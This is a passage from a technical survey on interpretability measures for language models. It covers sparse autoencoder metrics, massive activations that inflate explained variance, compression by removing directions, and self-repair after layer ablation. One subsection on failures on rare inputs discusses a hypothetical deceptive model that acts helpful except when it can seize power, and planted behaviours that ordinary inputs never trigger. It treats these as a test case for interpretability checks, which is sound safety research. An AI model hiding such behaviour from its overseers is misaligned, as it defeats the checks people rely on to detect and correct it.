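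TPP and SCR both did badly. With ten features ablated, the standard setting, TPP scores had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the match to the true features. For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 with ten features ablated but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even at the standard setting, 11 of the 35 SAEs scored higher on SCR than an artificial SAE that had the true directions and strengths built in. On Gemma 2 2B, both scores fell during training when Chanin ablated 500 features. These results make some of SAEBench's evidence about separating concepts less convincing, because it comes from these two tests.

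Probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks involving features that the SAEs had room to learn. But the probing tasks were often too easy. When the probe could use 16 features, nearly every SAE was over 99% accurate at detecting a single true feature, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Reconstruction error was the most stable measure and separated different SAEs most clearly. Chanin also trained four very similar kinds of SAE, three times each, and found that only 7 of 34 metrics, including all four reconstruction metrics, could reliably tell the kinds apart. The reconstruction metrics are therefore useful for detecting small changes, but they don't necessarily identify better features. Chanin points out that any repeatable function of the features could pass such a test. His comparison with the true features covers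 probing, TPP and SCR but not explained variance or loss recovered. Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data show how much reconstruction quality and recovery of the true features can differ.

Reconstruction measures detect one error that some other tests miss. Chanin shuffled an SAE's decoder so that each feature had another feature's direction. Probing accuracy barely changed (0.857 instead of 0.858), and the score for predicting when a feature is active from its written description barely changed either. These tests use only the encoder, so they don't measure whether the directions are right. Rebuilding the activations with the wrong directions would give a very poor reconstruction, which would lower both explained variance and loss recovered.

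### Failures on rare inputs

Loss recovered is an average over ordinary text, so it can hide a complete failure on rare but important inputs. Suppose a behaviour occurs on one token in a million, and splicing raises the loss by 10 on those tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.00001. If the original loss is 3 and the ablated loss is 12, loss recovered falls by about 0.0001 percentage points, which is too small to notice.

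AI safety researchers have argued that the measure cannot guarantee safety, using the extreme case of a highly capable model that behaves like a helpful assistant except when it has a chance to seize power. The explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" would account for all of the model's loss on ordinary text but leave out its attempts to seize power. To rule this out, an explanation would need to account for the loss on every possible input, because nobody knows in advance which inputs are dangerous. The objection would be weaker if people used the explanation in place of the original model, since they would then be relying on the behaviour they had tested.

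Defenders of the measure reply that it is meant to track progress in understanding models, not to certify them. They also argue that a deceptive model would probably reason about its deception on many ordinary inputs, so an understandable explanation that accounted for 99.9% of the loss would have to include that reasoning. This argument requires a check that the explanation matches the model's internal steps as well as its output. Causal scrubbing, for example, swaps activations between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and tests whether the model's behaviour stays the same. An explanation can also be used to raise an alarm when the model does something the explanation does not cover, which can work without a full understanding of the model.

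Critics answer that the missing 0.1% may be the part that matters, especially if someone has planted a behaviour that ordinary inputs never trigger. The argument about deceptive reasoning also gives little reason to trust a high SAE score, because it depends on people understanding the explanation, and researchers can calculate loss recovered without interpreting any features.

SAEs recovered few of the rare features in artificial activations, so they may be particularly weak on rare inputs. Researchers can partly correct for this by measuring the damage separately on unusual or dangerous inputs instead of averaging over ordinary text, but only for the inputs they think to include.

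## Massive activations: one direction that distorts both measures

Many language models contain a handful of activations that are thousands of times larger than the rest. These massive activations put so much variance in one direction that an SAE can explain over 99% of the total while missing a third of the variance in the other directions. They also distort ablation impact, because several SAE features may rebuild this direction together, and removing just one can do more damage than its role in the language model would justify.

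### A few very large numbers

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one whose size is over 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in its layer. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short sentence, one layer produces about 40,000 activations, of which at most four are massive. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. The massive activations always occur in the same two neurons, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

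Other models have massive activations at other tokens. In LLaMA2-13B only the first token has them, while in Mixtral-8x7B they also occur at words such as "and" and "of". According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has them at the first full stop, but they move to the start of the text if a special start marker comes first.

Massive activations appear abruptly. In LLaMA2-7B, they emerge in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces them to a single layer. *House of Cards* found that they originate in a feed-forward module, the part of a layer that processes each token separately.

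A few massive activations can dominate a layer's variance. Suppose one token in a hundred has an activation of 2,000 in one neuron, and all other tokens have 0 there. The variance of this neuron is 0.01 × 0.99 × 2,000² = 39,600. If the layer's other 4,095 neurons each have a variance of 0.25, they add up to about 1,024, so the one neuron accounts for 97.5% of the total. All of that neuron's variance comes from whether a token has the massive activation. If several neurons have massive activations at the same tokens, they vary together and form one principal component.

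Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component (PC1) held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

### Setting them to zero or to their mean

Sun and colleagues tested whether the models need these activations by overwriting them in the layer where they first appear and then running the rest of the model. The table gives perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tasks.

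| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, at most four numbers, destroys the model's performance, while zeroing the same number of median-sized activations does no harm. Replacing the massive activations with their means also does almost no harm. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the input.

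Zeroing massive activations and setting them to their mean have such different effects because the values hardly vary where they occur. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation has a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141 across texts. By the earlier displacement formula, zeroing it produces about 330 times the squared displacement of setting it to its mean.

Massive activations appear to act as a bias for the attention layers. From the layer where they appear onward, attention heads put most of their attention on the tokens that have them, which researchers call attention sinks. When Sun and colleagues trained models with explicit biases in the attention layers, the models no longer developed massive activations.

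The mean in this experiment is the average over the special tokens only. An average over all tokens would be close to zero, because most tokens have no massive activation, so ordinary mean ablation would have nearly the same effect as zero ablation. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) applies the same interventions to more models and uses separate means for starting tokens and other tokens.

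Delisle and Tan replaced the coordinate along PC1 in GPT-2 with its average over all tokens, which raised the loss from 3.93 to 4.73. Replacing it with its average at the same position in the text left the loss at 3.93. So although PC1 holds about 97% of the variance in this layer, the loss depends little on the part of it that position doesn't predict. In Qwen-2.5-7B, using the average over all tokens raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, and using the average for each position still raised it to 4.44. Position predicts the coordinate less well in Qwen because its massive activations also occur later in the text.

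### How one component hides the error in the rest

Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs on the middle layer of each model, using the same data but usually five random starting points, or seeds. Each SAE had four features per dimension and could use 64 features at a time.

To see how PC1 distorts explained variance, let $V$ be the total variance and $w$ the share along PC1. Let $E_1$ be the SAE's mean squared error along PC1 and $E_\perp$ its error in all other directions. The errors are perpendicular, so they add up, and the fraction of variance unexplained is

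$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = \frac{E_1 + E_\perp}{V} = w\,\frac{E_1}{wV} + (1-w)\,\frac{E_\perp}{(1-w)V}.$$

The last fraction is the FVU outside PC1, which Delisle and Tan call content FVU. In their SAEs, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Leaving it out gives

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

They call $1/(1-w)$ the dominance factor. It matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in all nine models they checked. In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888, so everything outside PC1 makes up only 0.112% of the variance. The SAEs failed to explain 33% of that remainder, but this is only 0.037% of the total variance, so they still explained 99.96% of the total. An SAE that reproduced only PC1 would explain 99.89%.

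The next table gives the same comparison for all nine models. The last column is the increase in loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Explained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio of the two FVUs | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 891 | 0.115 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 | 0.081 |
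| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 | 0.089 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 98.72% | 28.4% | 22 | 0.238 |
| Pythia-160M | 93.1% | 98.97% | 14.9% | 14 | 0.159 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 97.96% | 11.3% | 5.5 | 0.176 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 | 0.089 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 | 0.080 |

Qwen's SAEs explain the largest share of total variance and Gemma-2-9B's explain the smallest, but Qwen's explain the smallest share outside PC1. Replacing the activations also increases the loss more in Qwen than in Gemma-2-9B, even though Qwen's SAEs leave far less of the total variance unexplained. Content FVU does not predict the increase in loss across models either. Pythia-70M has the lowest content FVU but the second-largest increase, which is possible because content FVU still ignores how sensitive the model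 is to each direction.

### Why the most damaging features don't recur

Delisle and Tan ranked the features in each SAE by ablation damage, meaning the rise in the language model's loss when they set a feature to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if SAEs trained from other seeds contained a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. If ablation damage identified what matters for the language model's performance, the most damaging features should be shared most often.

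In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most damaging features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In Qwen-2.5-7B and the three larger Pythia models, the number without a match was between 43.5 and 48.

This happens because an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many ways. Suppose an activation lies 10 units along PC1 and has no other component. In a plane whose first axis is PC1, it is (10, 0). One feature pointing along PC1 can rebuild it with a strength of 10. Two features that are mostly perpendicular to PC1, (0.2, 0.98) and (0.2, −0.98), can also rebuild it if each has a strength of 25. Their components along PC1 add up to 10, and their other components cancel.

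| Features removed | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (10, 0) | 0 |
| One | (5, 24.5) or (5, −24.5) | 625 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 100 |

Removing one feature causes over six times the squared error of removing both. Most of this error lies outside PC1, in a direction that was not in the activation. In the earlier examples, the parts that cancelled were in the network itself, but here they exist only in the SAE's reconstruction.

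TopK training doesn't favour one solution over another, because it limits the number of active features but not their strength. The parts that cancel can lie along any direction perpendicular to PC1. If another run uses a third dimension instead, its features are (0.2, 0, 0.98) and (0.2, 0, −0.98), and their cosine similarity with the original pair is only 0.04. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many perfect solutions exist when all the activations lie along one direction.

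Real SAEs show the expected pattern. Each has between 38 and 106 "tiles", Delisle and Tan's name for features partly aligned with PC1. Tiles make up about 1% of the features in use, but their share of the total ablation damage is 2 to 66 times as large. At most 2.6% of tiles recur in another run. Features almost perpendicular to PC1 recur at the ordinary rate, and the few that point almost exactly along it recur in every run.

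### Separating the two parts of a feature

If broken cancellation causes the damage, removing only the part of a feature outside PC1 should do about as much harm as removing the whole feature. Delisle and Tan tested this on the 50 most damaging features in each model, removing one whole feature or one of its parts at a time and adding up the increases in loss.

| Model | Whole feature | Part along PC1 | Part outside PC1 |
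|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 4.71 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.68 | 0.56 | 2.35 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.79 | −0.02 | 0.84 |

The part outside PC1 accounts for nearly all the damage, even though PC1 holds most of the variance. This result alone doesn't prove that cancellation is responsible, because Gemma-2-2B shows the same pattern, and most of its top features are ordinary ones that recur in other runs. An ordinary feature has almost no component along PC1, so its damage must come from the part outside PC1.

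Removing the features together is more informative. When Delisle and Tan removed all 50 of Qwen's top features at once, the parts along PC1 raised the loss by 4.43 and the parts outside it by only 1.98. When they removed the features one at a time, the increases from the parts along PC1 added up to just 0.28. This would be expected if each feature rebuilds part of PC1. Removing one feature's part would then do little harm, but removing all of them would remove the component that the model needs. The parts outside PC1 would disappear together and no longer leave a large error.

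Delisle and Tan also measured cancellation directly. For a group of features more aligned with PC1 than usual, they added up the squared lengths of the features' parts outside PC1, then divided the total by the squared length of the sum of those parts. The ratio is 1 for perpendicular parts and rises as the parts cancel. It was 457 in Qwen and 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for random groups of the same size.

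The replacement value affects how serious the problem looks. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the 50 most damaging features recurred under zero ablation and 4% under mean ablation. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each positive strength with another positive strength of the same feature, 83% recurred. This may be because a tile has a similar strength each time it rebuilds a massive activation, so the replacement leaves the cancellation mostly intact. In Pythia-1.4B, however, the same method raised the figure only from 6% to 27.5%.

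### Penalising strength or removing the component

The two-feature solution in the example needs a total strength of 50, while a single aligned feature needs 10. A penalty on total strength should therefore favour the aligned feature. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty to TopK training raised the share of top features that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%. Sparsity and content FVU changed by less than 1%. Standard ReLU SAEs, which already have this penalty, had recurrence rates of 95 to 100% in all eight models tested.

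The penalty increased the number of partly aligned features in GPT-2 from 65 to 1,307, rather than simply replacing the tiles with one aligned feature, as one would expect from the example. Partly aligned features still made up 73% of the top 50. Most of them now recurred in other runs, so the penalty made the solution more consistent but did not simplify it.

Delisle and Tan's main correction, called bypass, removes PC1 before training. With $v_1$ as the unit vector along PC1 and $\mu$ as the mean activation, the SAE receives

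$$x' = (x - \mu) - \big(v_1 \cdot (x - \mu)\big)\,v_1.$$

After the SAE rebuilds $x'$, the removed component and the mean are added back, so the language model still gets the bias it needs. In the models where top features had recurred less often than average, bypass raised their recurrence rate from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

Bypass also improved reconstruction. Without it, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active features on PC1 for tokens with massive activations. In Qwen, bypass cut content FVU from 33% to 22% and the increase in loss from 0.115 to 0.065. The other models improved much less, with content FVU falling by 0.8 to 4.9% of its original value. Bypass carries PC1 as an extra number, but Qwen kept 99.4% of the improvement with one fewer SAE feature to compensate.

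Whitening the activations, as Saraswatula and Klindt did, cut Qwen's content FVU about as much as bypass did. But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value, while bypass lowered it.

For an existing SAE, researchers can exclude from the ranking any feature that aligns more than slightly with PC1. This removes 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recur. In GPT-2, the average damage from ablating a top feature falls from 0.097 to 0.013, so most of the original damage came from the excluded features.

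Delisle and Tan also tested whether the new rankings identify features that control behaviour. They chose five features from the top 50 of each ranking and copied their strengths from a sentence with a singular subject to one with a plural subject, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if the model switched between "is" and "are", but did not switch when the strengths came from a sentence where only another noun had changed. In Pythia-1.4B, edits to features from the original ranking succeeded on 0% of sentences, the same as edits to random features. Leaving out the aligned features raised this to 32%, and bypass raised it to 37.5%. The gains were smaller in GPT-2 and Qwen, at no more than 9%, and the success rate in Gemma-2-2B stayed at about 64% with every ranking.

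Neither correction makes SAEs reliable in general. Across whole dictionaries, only 44 to 68% of features recurred with bypass, about the same as before. Bypass changed average probe accuracy by less than one percentage point. It also copies PC1 from the original activation instead of explaining it, so a complete account of the layer still needs a separate explanation of what PC1 does.

### Where the problem is weak or absent

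The effect depends on how much variance lies along PC1. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 holds 70 to 78% of the variance, the most damaging features recur more often than average. Llama-3.1-8B is an intermediate case. 39.5% of its top 50 features are shared, compared with 66% of its whole dictionary. Its tiles are active almost only at the start-of-text marker, so they affect the average loss less.

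The layer matters too. In a middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 accounts for about 93% of the variance, and 8% of the top features recur. In the last layer, PC1 accounts for 11%, and 96% of the top features recur even without bypass.

Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out a few tokens. Excluding the first position lowers PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but leaves it at 99.7% in Qwen. In Gemma-2-2B, running the model without the usual start marker lowers the share from 77% to 9%. An explained variance figure can therefore change greatly with the choice of tokens, even for the same SAE and layer.

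Many published SAEs avoid most of the distortion through preprocessing. For example, OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 rescale every activation vector to the same length. Content FVU is 1.03 times total FVU in the rescaled units, but 10.9 times total FVU in the original units.

Qwen Scope's SAEs were trained without extremely large activations, so tests that include those activations can give very misleading figures. On all tokens, one of the SAEs explained 85% of the total variance, but its error outside PC1 was nearly 16 times the variance there, so predicting the average activation would have been far more accurate outside PC1. After Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, the SAE left, by either measure, 28% of the variance unexplained.

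The distortion also occurs in the image model DINOv2, where PC1 holds 96% of the variance. SAEs leave 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside PC1. In a version trained with extra tokens for storing internal information, PC1 holds only 4% of the variance, and the two FVUs are almost equal.

### Large dimensions that carry the answer

Researchers found a related mismatch before SAEs were in use. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) studied cosine similarity between the activation vectors of words in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the later layers, one to five neurons, which they call rogue dimensions, largely determined how similar two words appeared. In one layer of XLNet, a single neuron contributed over 99% of the average similarity.

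Timkey and van Schijndel then zeroed each neuron in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The neurons that dominated similarity did not have a dominant effect on the predictions. This is consistent with the collapse that Sun and colleagues caused, because they intervened near the start of the network, where many attention layers still depended on the massive activations. To correct similarity measures, Timkey and van Schijndel standardise each neuron by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

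However, a dominant direction can carry useful information. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, further trained eight small language models on five yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. They then tried to do each task using only the highest-variance neuron in the last layer, answering according to whether its value was above or below a chosen threshold.

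In GPT-2, this rule was right 79.7% of the time on average, compared with 81.9% for the full model. On film reviews, the two were almost equal at 91.7% and 91.8%. The rule did much worse in BERT, averaging 69.4% compared with 83.6% for the full model, but a different high-variance neuron was often enough. For example, on a task about whether a sentence answers a question, the neuron with the fifth-highest variance came within 1% of BERT's full accuracy. Across most models and tasks, neurons with more variance did better on their own.

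Rudman and colleagues conclude that this one neuron's value drives the model's decisions. Because the threshold is a newly fitted readout, their test shows only that the neuron contains the answer, not that the model uses that information. They note that their results cover only yes-or-no tasks and small models.

How much task information a high-variance direction carries can depend on whether the model has been trained on the task. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on GPT-2's middle layer without first training GPT-2 itself on the tasks. Across four text classification tasks, the classifiers averaged 38% accuracy using PC1 alone and 80% using the full activations, with or without PC1. When Rudman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on their tasks, the average variance of its highest-variance neuron rose from 619 to 3,512. Leaving out the largest direction would lose little task information in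 Delisle and Tan's model, but could remove most of the evidence a simple readout uses in a model trained on the task.

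## Removing directions and layers from language models

Engineers compress language models so they need less memory and computation to run. Some compression methods delete the lowest-variance directions throughout a model, which makes them a keep-only test on a much larger scale than most interpretability experiments. The largest models can lose a quarter of their directions with little loss of accuracy, but the share of variance kept poorly predicts the damage. Retraining after the cut can also hide what the removed parts normally do, as can self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a missing one.

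### Rewriting a layer in principal components

Waleffe and Rekatsinas (2020), in *Principal Component Networks*, used PCA to shrink image classifiers. A layer multiplies its input activations $h$ by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a bias $b$. If $\mu$ is the mean activation and the columns of $V$ are the principal components, then

$$hW + b = (h-\mu)V \cdot V^\top W + (b + \mu W).$$

Both sides give the same numbers, but on the right the layer's inputs are coordinates along the principal components, and each row of $V^\top W$ holds the weights for one component. Deleting the last rows removes the components with the least variance. The new bias still includes the mean activation, so deleting these rows is the same as mean-ablating those components.

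The full method has four steps.

1. Train a wide network for a few epochs.
2. Run PCA on the input activations of each chosen layer.
3. Rewrite the layer's weights as above and delete the rows for low-variance components.
4. Train the smaller network to the end.

In a digit classifier with 450 hidden neurons, just over 40 components had a variance above 0.1. They don't necessarily explain nearly all the variance, because the other 410 or so could have a combined variance of up to 41, and the total variance of 450 neurons with outputs between 0 and 1 is at most 112.5.

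For their main results, Waleffe and Rekatsinas set the number of components directly instead of aiming to explain a set share of the variance. In VGG-19, for example, they kept 350 of 25,088 input dimensions in one layer and 400 of 4,096 in the next.

| Network | Dataset | Parameters removed | Original accuracy | Accuracy of smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv4 | CIFAR-10 | 96% | 75.16% | 77.25% |
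| WideResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 69% | 93.60% | 93.52% |
| VGG-19 | ImageNet | 81% | 70.99% | 70.27% |
| WideResNet-50 | ImageNet | 36% | 77.52% | 77.64% |

These accuracies are weak evidence of completeness because most of the training came after the cut. The researchers cut WideResNet-20 after epoch 15 of 182, so the remaining weights had 167 epochs to adapt. The result shows that a smaller network can learn the task from these directions, but the original network may still have relied on the removed directions.

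Components with high variance were not always useful. In one layer of Conv4, about 50 components had a variance above 0.1 after two epochs, when test accuracy was 70%. The number reached about 200 by epoch five, when accuracy peaked at 75%, and kept growing rapidly as the network overfitted its training images. Waleffe and Rekatsinas attribute the later components to noise.

### Slicing a language model

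Rewriting one layer at a time is harder in a transformer, because all the layers share the residual stream. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, solved this with a property of RMSNorm, a step between layers that divides each activation vector by its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so for any rotation $Q$,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xQ)\,Q^\top = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

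A researcher can rotate one layer's output and undo the rotation at the next layer's input without changing the model's final output. SliceGPT uses this property.

1. Convert any other normalisation steps to RMSNorm by moving their extra operations into neighbouring weight matrices.
2. Run sample text through the model and find the principal components of the normalised activations at each layer, measured from zero instead of from the mean.
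3. Rotate the weights so that each coordinate corresponds to one component. The components differ between layers, so add a matrix to each residual connection that converts one set of coordinates into the next.
4. Delete the rows and columns for the lowest-ranked components.

The deletion amounts to zero ablation in the rotated coordinates. Normalisation gives every token's vector the same length, so a few tokens with massive activations can't dominate the ranking just because of their size.

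The next table shows the effect of removing 25% of the dimensions. Accuracy is the average over five multiple-choice tasks. The researchers found the components using either Wikipedia text or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. For the last column, they also briefly trained the sliced model on Alpaca. They found no training settings that helped the OPT models.

| Model | Perplexity, intact | Perplexity, sliced | Accuracy, intact | Sliced using Wikipedia | Sliced using Alpaca | Sliced and retrained |
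|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 10.85 | 11.90 | 60.7% | 54.3% | 58.0% | – |
| OPT 66B | 9.33 | 9.68 | 66.2% | 65.2% | 65.3% | – |
| Llama-2 7B | 5.47 | 7.24 | 69.0% | 55.5% | 60.9% | 63.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.32 | 4.60 | 76.6% | 69.8% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

OPT 66B loses only one percentage point of accuracy without any retraining, which is good evidence that the deleted directions contribute little to its performance on these tasks. Llama-2 7B loses 13.5 points when the components are computed from Wikipedia text. It keeps 80% of its original accuracy, but guessing would score about 35%, so it keeps only about 60% of its advantage over guessing.

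The choice of sample text alone changes the accuracy of the sliced Llama-2 7B by over five points. A direction that hardly varies on Wikipedia may vary a lot on questions, so whether a direction has low variance depends on both the model and the text. Loss and accuracy can also rank the damage differently. Slicing raises the loss by 0.33 in Llama-2 70B and 0.28 in Llama-2 7B, yet the larger model loses only half as much accuracy.

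Retraining recovers much of the lost performance in the Llama models, but it weakens the evidence about completeness for the same reason that retraining the readouts does for random neurons. The figures before retraining are a better test of whether the original model needed the deleted directions.

SliceGPT normally removes the same number of dimensions from every layer. To test variance as a guide to how much to cut from each layer, Ashkboos and colleagues instead discarded the same share of variance in every layer, keeping the total cut at about 25%. This lowered perplexity by 0.12 to 0.28 in four OPT models but raised it in all three Llama-2 models, by 0.79 in the 7B model and by less than 0.2 in the others. Losing the same share of variance therefore did not do equal damage in every layer of Llama-2.

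Variance was more useful for comparing the two model families. It is spread more evenly across components in Llama-2 7B than in OPT 6.7B, so fewer of Llama-2 7B's components look safe to remove. As the table shows, slicing did more damage to Llama-2 7B.

### Keeping 99.9% of the variance

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, removed much more from GPT-2's activations, which severely damaged the model. The model has 12 blocks (pairs of attention and feed-forward layers), numbered from 0 to 11. After block 3, two of the 768 principal components hold 90% of the variance. Salfati projected the activations in blocks 3 to 8 onto the top components and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

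| Components kept | Variance kept | Perplexity | Rise in loss | Unexplained outside the top two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.3 | about 50% |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.4 | about 10% |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.1 | about 1% |
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 | 0% |

The two dominant components inflate the explained variance, as happens in models with massive activations. This explains only part of the mismatch. Keeping 256 components loses about 1% of the variance outside the top two, yet perplexity still triples.

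The result is consistent with SliceGPT. Keeping 256 of 768 components removes two thirds of them, and when Ashkboos and colleagues removed half the dimensions of Llama-2 7B, perplexity also tripled, from 5.47 to 17.17.

Salfati also used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to look for the directions in block 15 of Mistral 7B that best predict the output of the final block. CCA finds the directions in two layers whose activations are most strongly correlated. The top 128 CCA directions and the top 128 principal components overlapped by 4%. Two random sets of 128 perpendicular directions in this 4,096-dimensional space would overlap by about 3% on average, if overlap means the average share of a direction that lies within the space spanned by the other set.

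High-variance directions may still be important despite the small overlap. Correlation depends little on scale, so a direction can rank highly in CCA even if it hardly varies. CCA also measures how well one layer predicts another, and a direction can predict the final output without causing it.

Salfati proposes that a direction's importance is its variance times its sensitivity, much like the formula for a linear readout. To estimate sensitivity, Salfati added noise along each principal component of GPT-2 and measured the change in the probability of the next token. Sensitivity was about the same for all 768 components. If sensitivity is uniform, the formula makes importance as concentrated as variance, so the top two components should hold about 90% of it. Salfati instead concludes that importance is spread broadly and that no direction is safe to discard, which doesn't follow from the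 formula.

The projection results are therefore evidence against either the formula or the sensitivity estimates. One possible problem is the size of the noise, which always had a standard deviation of 1% of the activation vector's length. A component with a hundred-thousandth of the average squared length is typically only about 0.3% of the vector's length, so the noise would be about three times as large as the component's usual values. Adding such noise may have a very different effect from removing the component.

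The study's caveat about input distributions applies to any test that changes several layers. In Mistral 7B, a linear formula explained 93% of what the last block adds to the residual stream, and replacing the block with this formula raised perplexity by only 1.71. But when a test replaced five blocks in sequence, the share explained fell from 94% to 60%, and perplexity rose by 151. Each replacement changes the activations that later blocks receive, so formulas fitted to the intact model no longer match. Likewise, principal components calculated from an intact model may not suit a model with cuts in earlier blocks. This mismatch may build up over six blocks and cause some of the damage in the table.

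The experiments used two models, one dataset and only 16 text samples for evaluation, so the exact figures are uncertain. *Quantization Dominates Rank Reduction for KV-Cache Compression* (Salfati, 2026) supports the claim that low-variance directions matter collectively. It compared two ways of shrinking the attention data that a model stores while it processes text: discarding dimensions, and keeping them all but storing each number less precisely. For the same amount of storage, reducing precision gave a perplexity 4 to 364 points lower (better) than discarding dimensions across five models.

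Other methods choose directions by their effect on the output. *Beyond Variance* (2026) ranks them using Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to small changes. In Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, the dimensions that mattered for factual knowledge often had low variance but high sensitivity. At half the original rank, this method preserved 6 to 8% more accuracy on knowledge tests than variance-based methods. One would expect this if damage depends on sensitivity as well as variance.

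### Removing minor components of the weights

Removing part of a model can also make it more accurate. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced LASER, which simplifies one weight matrix at a time. Singular value decomposition writes the matrix as a sum of simple components,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top,$$

where each component reads the input along $v_i$, multiplies it by $\sigma_i$ and writes the result along $u_i$. LASER keeps the components with the largest $\sigma_i$ and deletes the rest, without retraining.

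In the language model GPT-J, removing the minor components of a single weight matrix raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 13.1% to 24.0%. The gains came mostly from facts that were rare in the training data. When Sharma and colleagues kept only the minor components, the model often gave a wrong answer of the right type or a common word such as "the". They suggest that these components hold competing answers that interfere with the correct one.

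Simplifying matrices did not always help. In the early layers, it reduced performance on these questions. GPT-J's accuracy on another question set barely changed, from 19.6% to 19.5%, and its perplexity on its training data rose slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0. Sharma and colleagues searched for the best matrix and number of components separately for each task, then tested their choice on other questions. The results therefore show the effect of the best cut rather than the general effect of removing minor components.

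LASER also doesn't test whether low-variance directions in the activations are dispensable. The size of $\sigma_i$ depends only on the weights, while the variance that a component writes along $u_i$ also depends on its input:

$$\mathrm{Var}(u_i \cdot Wx) = \sigma_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(v_i \cdot x).$$

Suppose a matrix has two components with $\sigma$ values of 10 and 1, and the input variances along their directions are 0.01 and 4. Their output variances are 1 and 4, so deleting the component with the smaller $\sigma$ removes 80% of the output variance. Deleting a component from one matrix leaves the direction $u_i$ in the residual stream, where other layers can still write to it and read from it.

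Although accuracy was higher without the minor components, a complete explanation of the original model would have to include them, because they changed its answers, often for the worse.

### When later layers compensate

Removing a whole layer often does less damage than the layer's normal contribution would suggest. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters, measuring each layer's importance in two ways on prompts that ask for a fact.

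- The direct effect is the amount that a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. They calculated it by passing the layer's output straight to the final output weights, with the normalisation factor held fixed.
- The total effect is the change in the same logit when they ablated the layer and let the rest of the model respond. They used resample ablation, with replacement values from 15 other prompts.

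For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measures were also only weakly correlated, except in the late layers.

The difference arises because later layers change what they add. If $c_l$ is the direct effect of layer $l$ in the intact model and $\tilde c_l$ its effect after the ablation of layer $k$, then with the normalisation factor fixed and layer $k$'s own effect reduced to zero,

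$$\text{damage} = c_k - \sum_{l > k} (\tilde c_l - c_l).$$

Suppose an attention layer adds 4 to the logit. When it is removed, a later attention layer adds 3 instead of 1, and a later feed-forward layer subtracts 1 instead of 2. The logit therefore falls by 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, a quarter of the removed layer's normal contribution.

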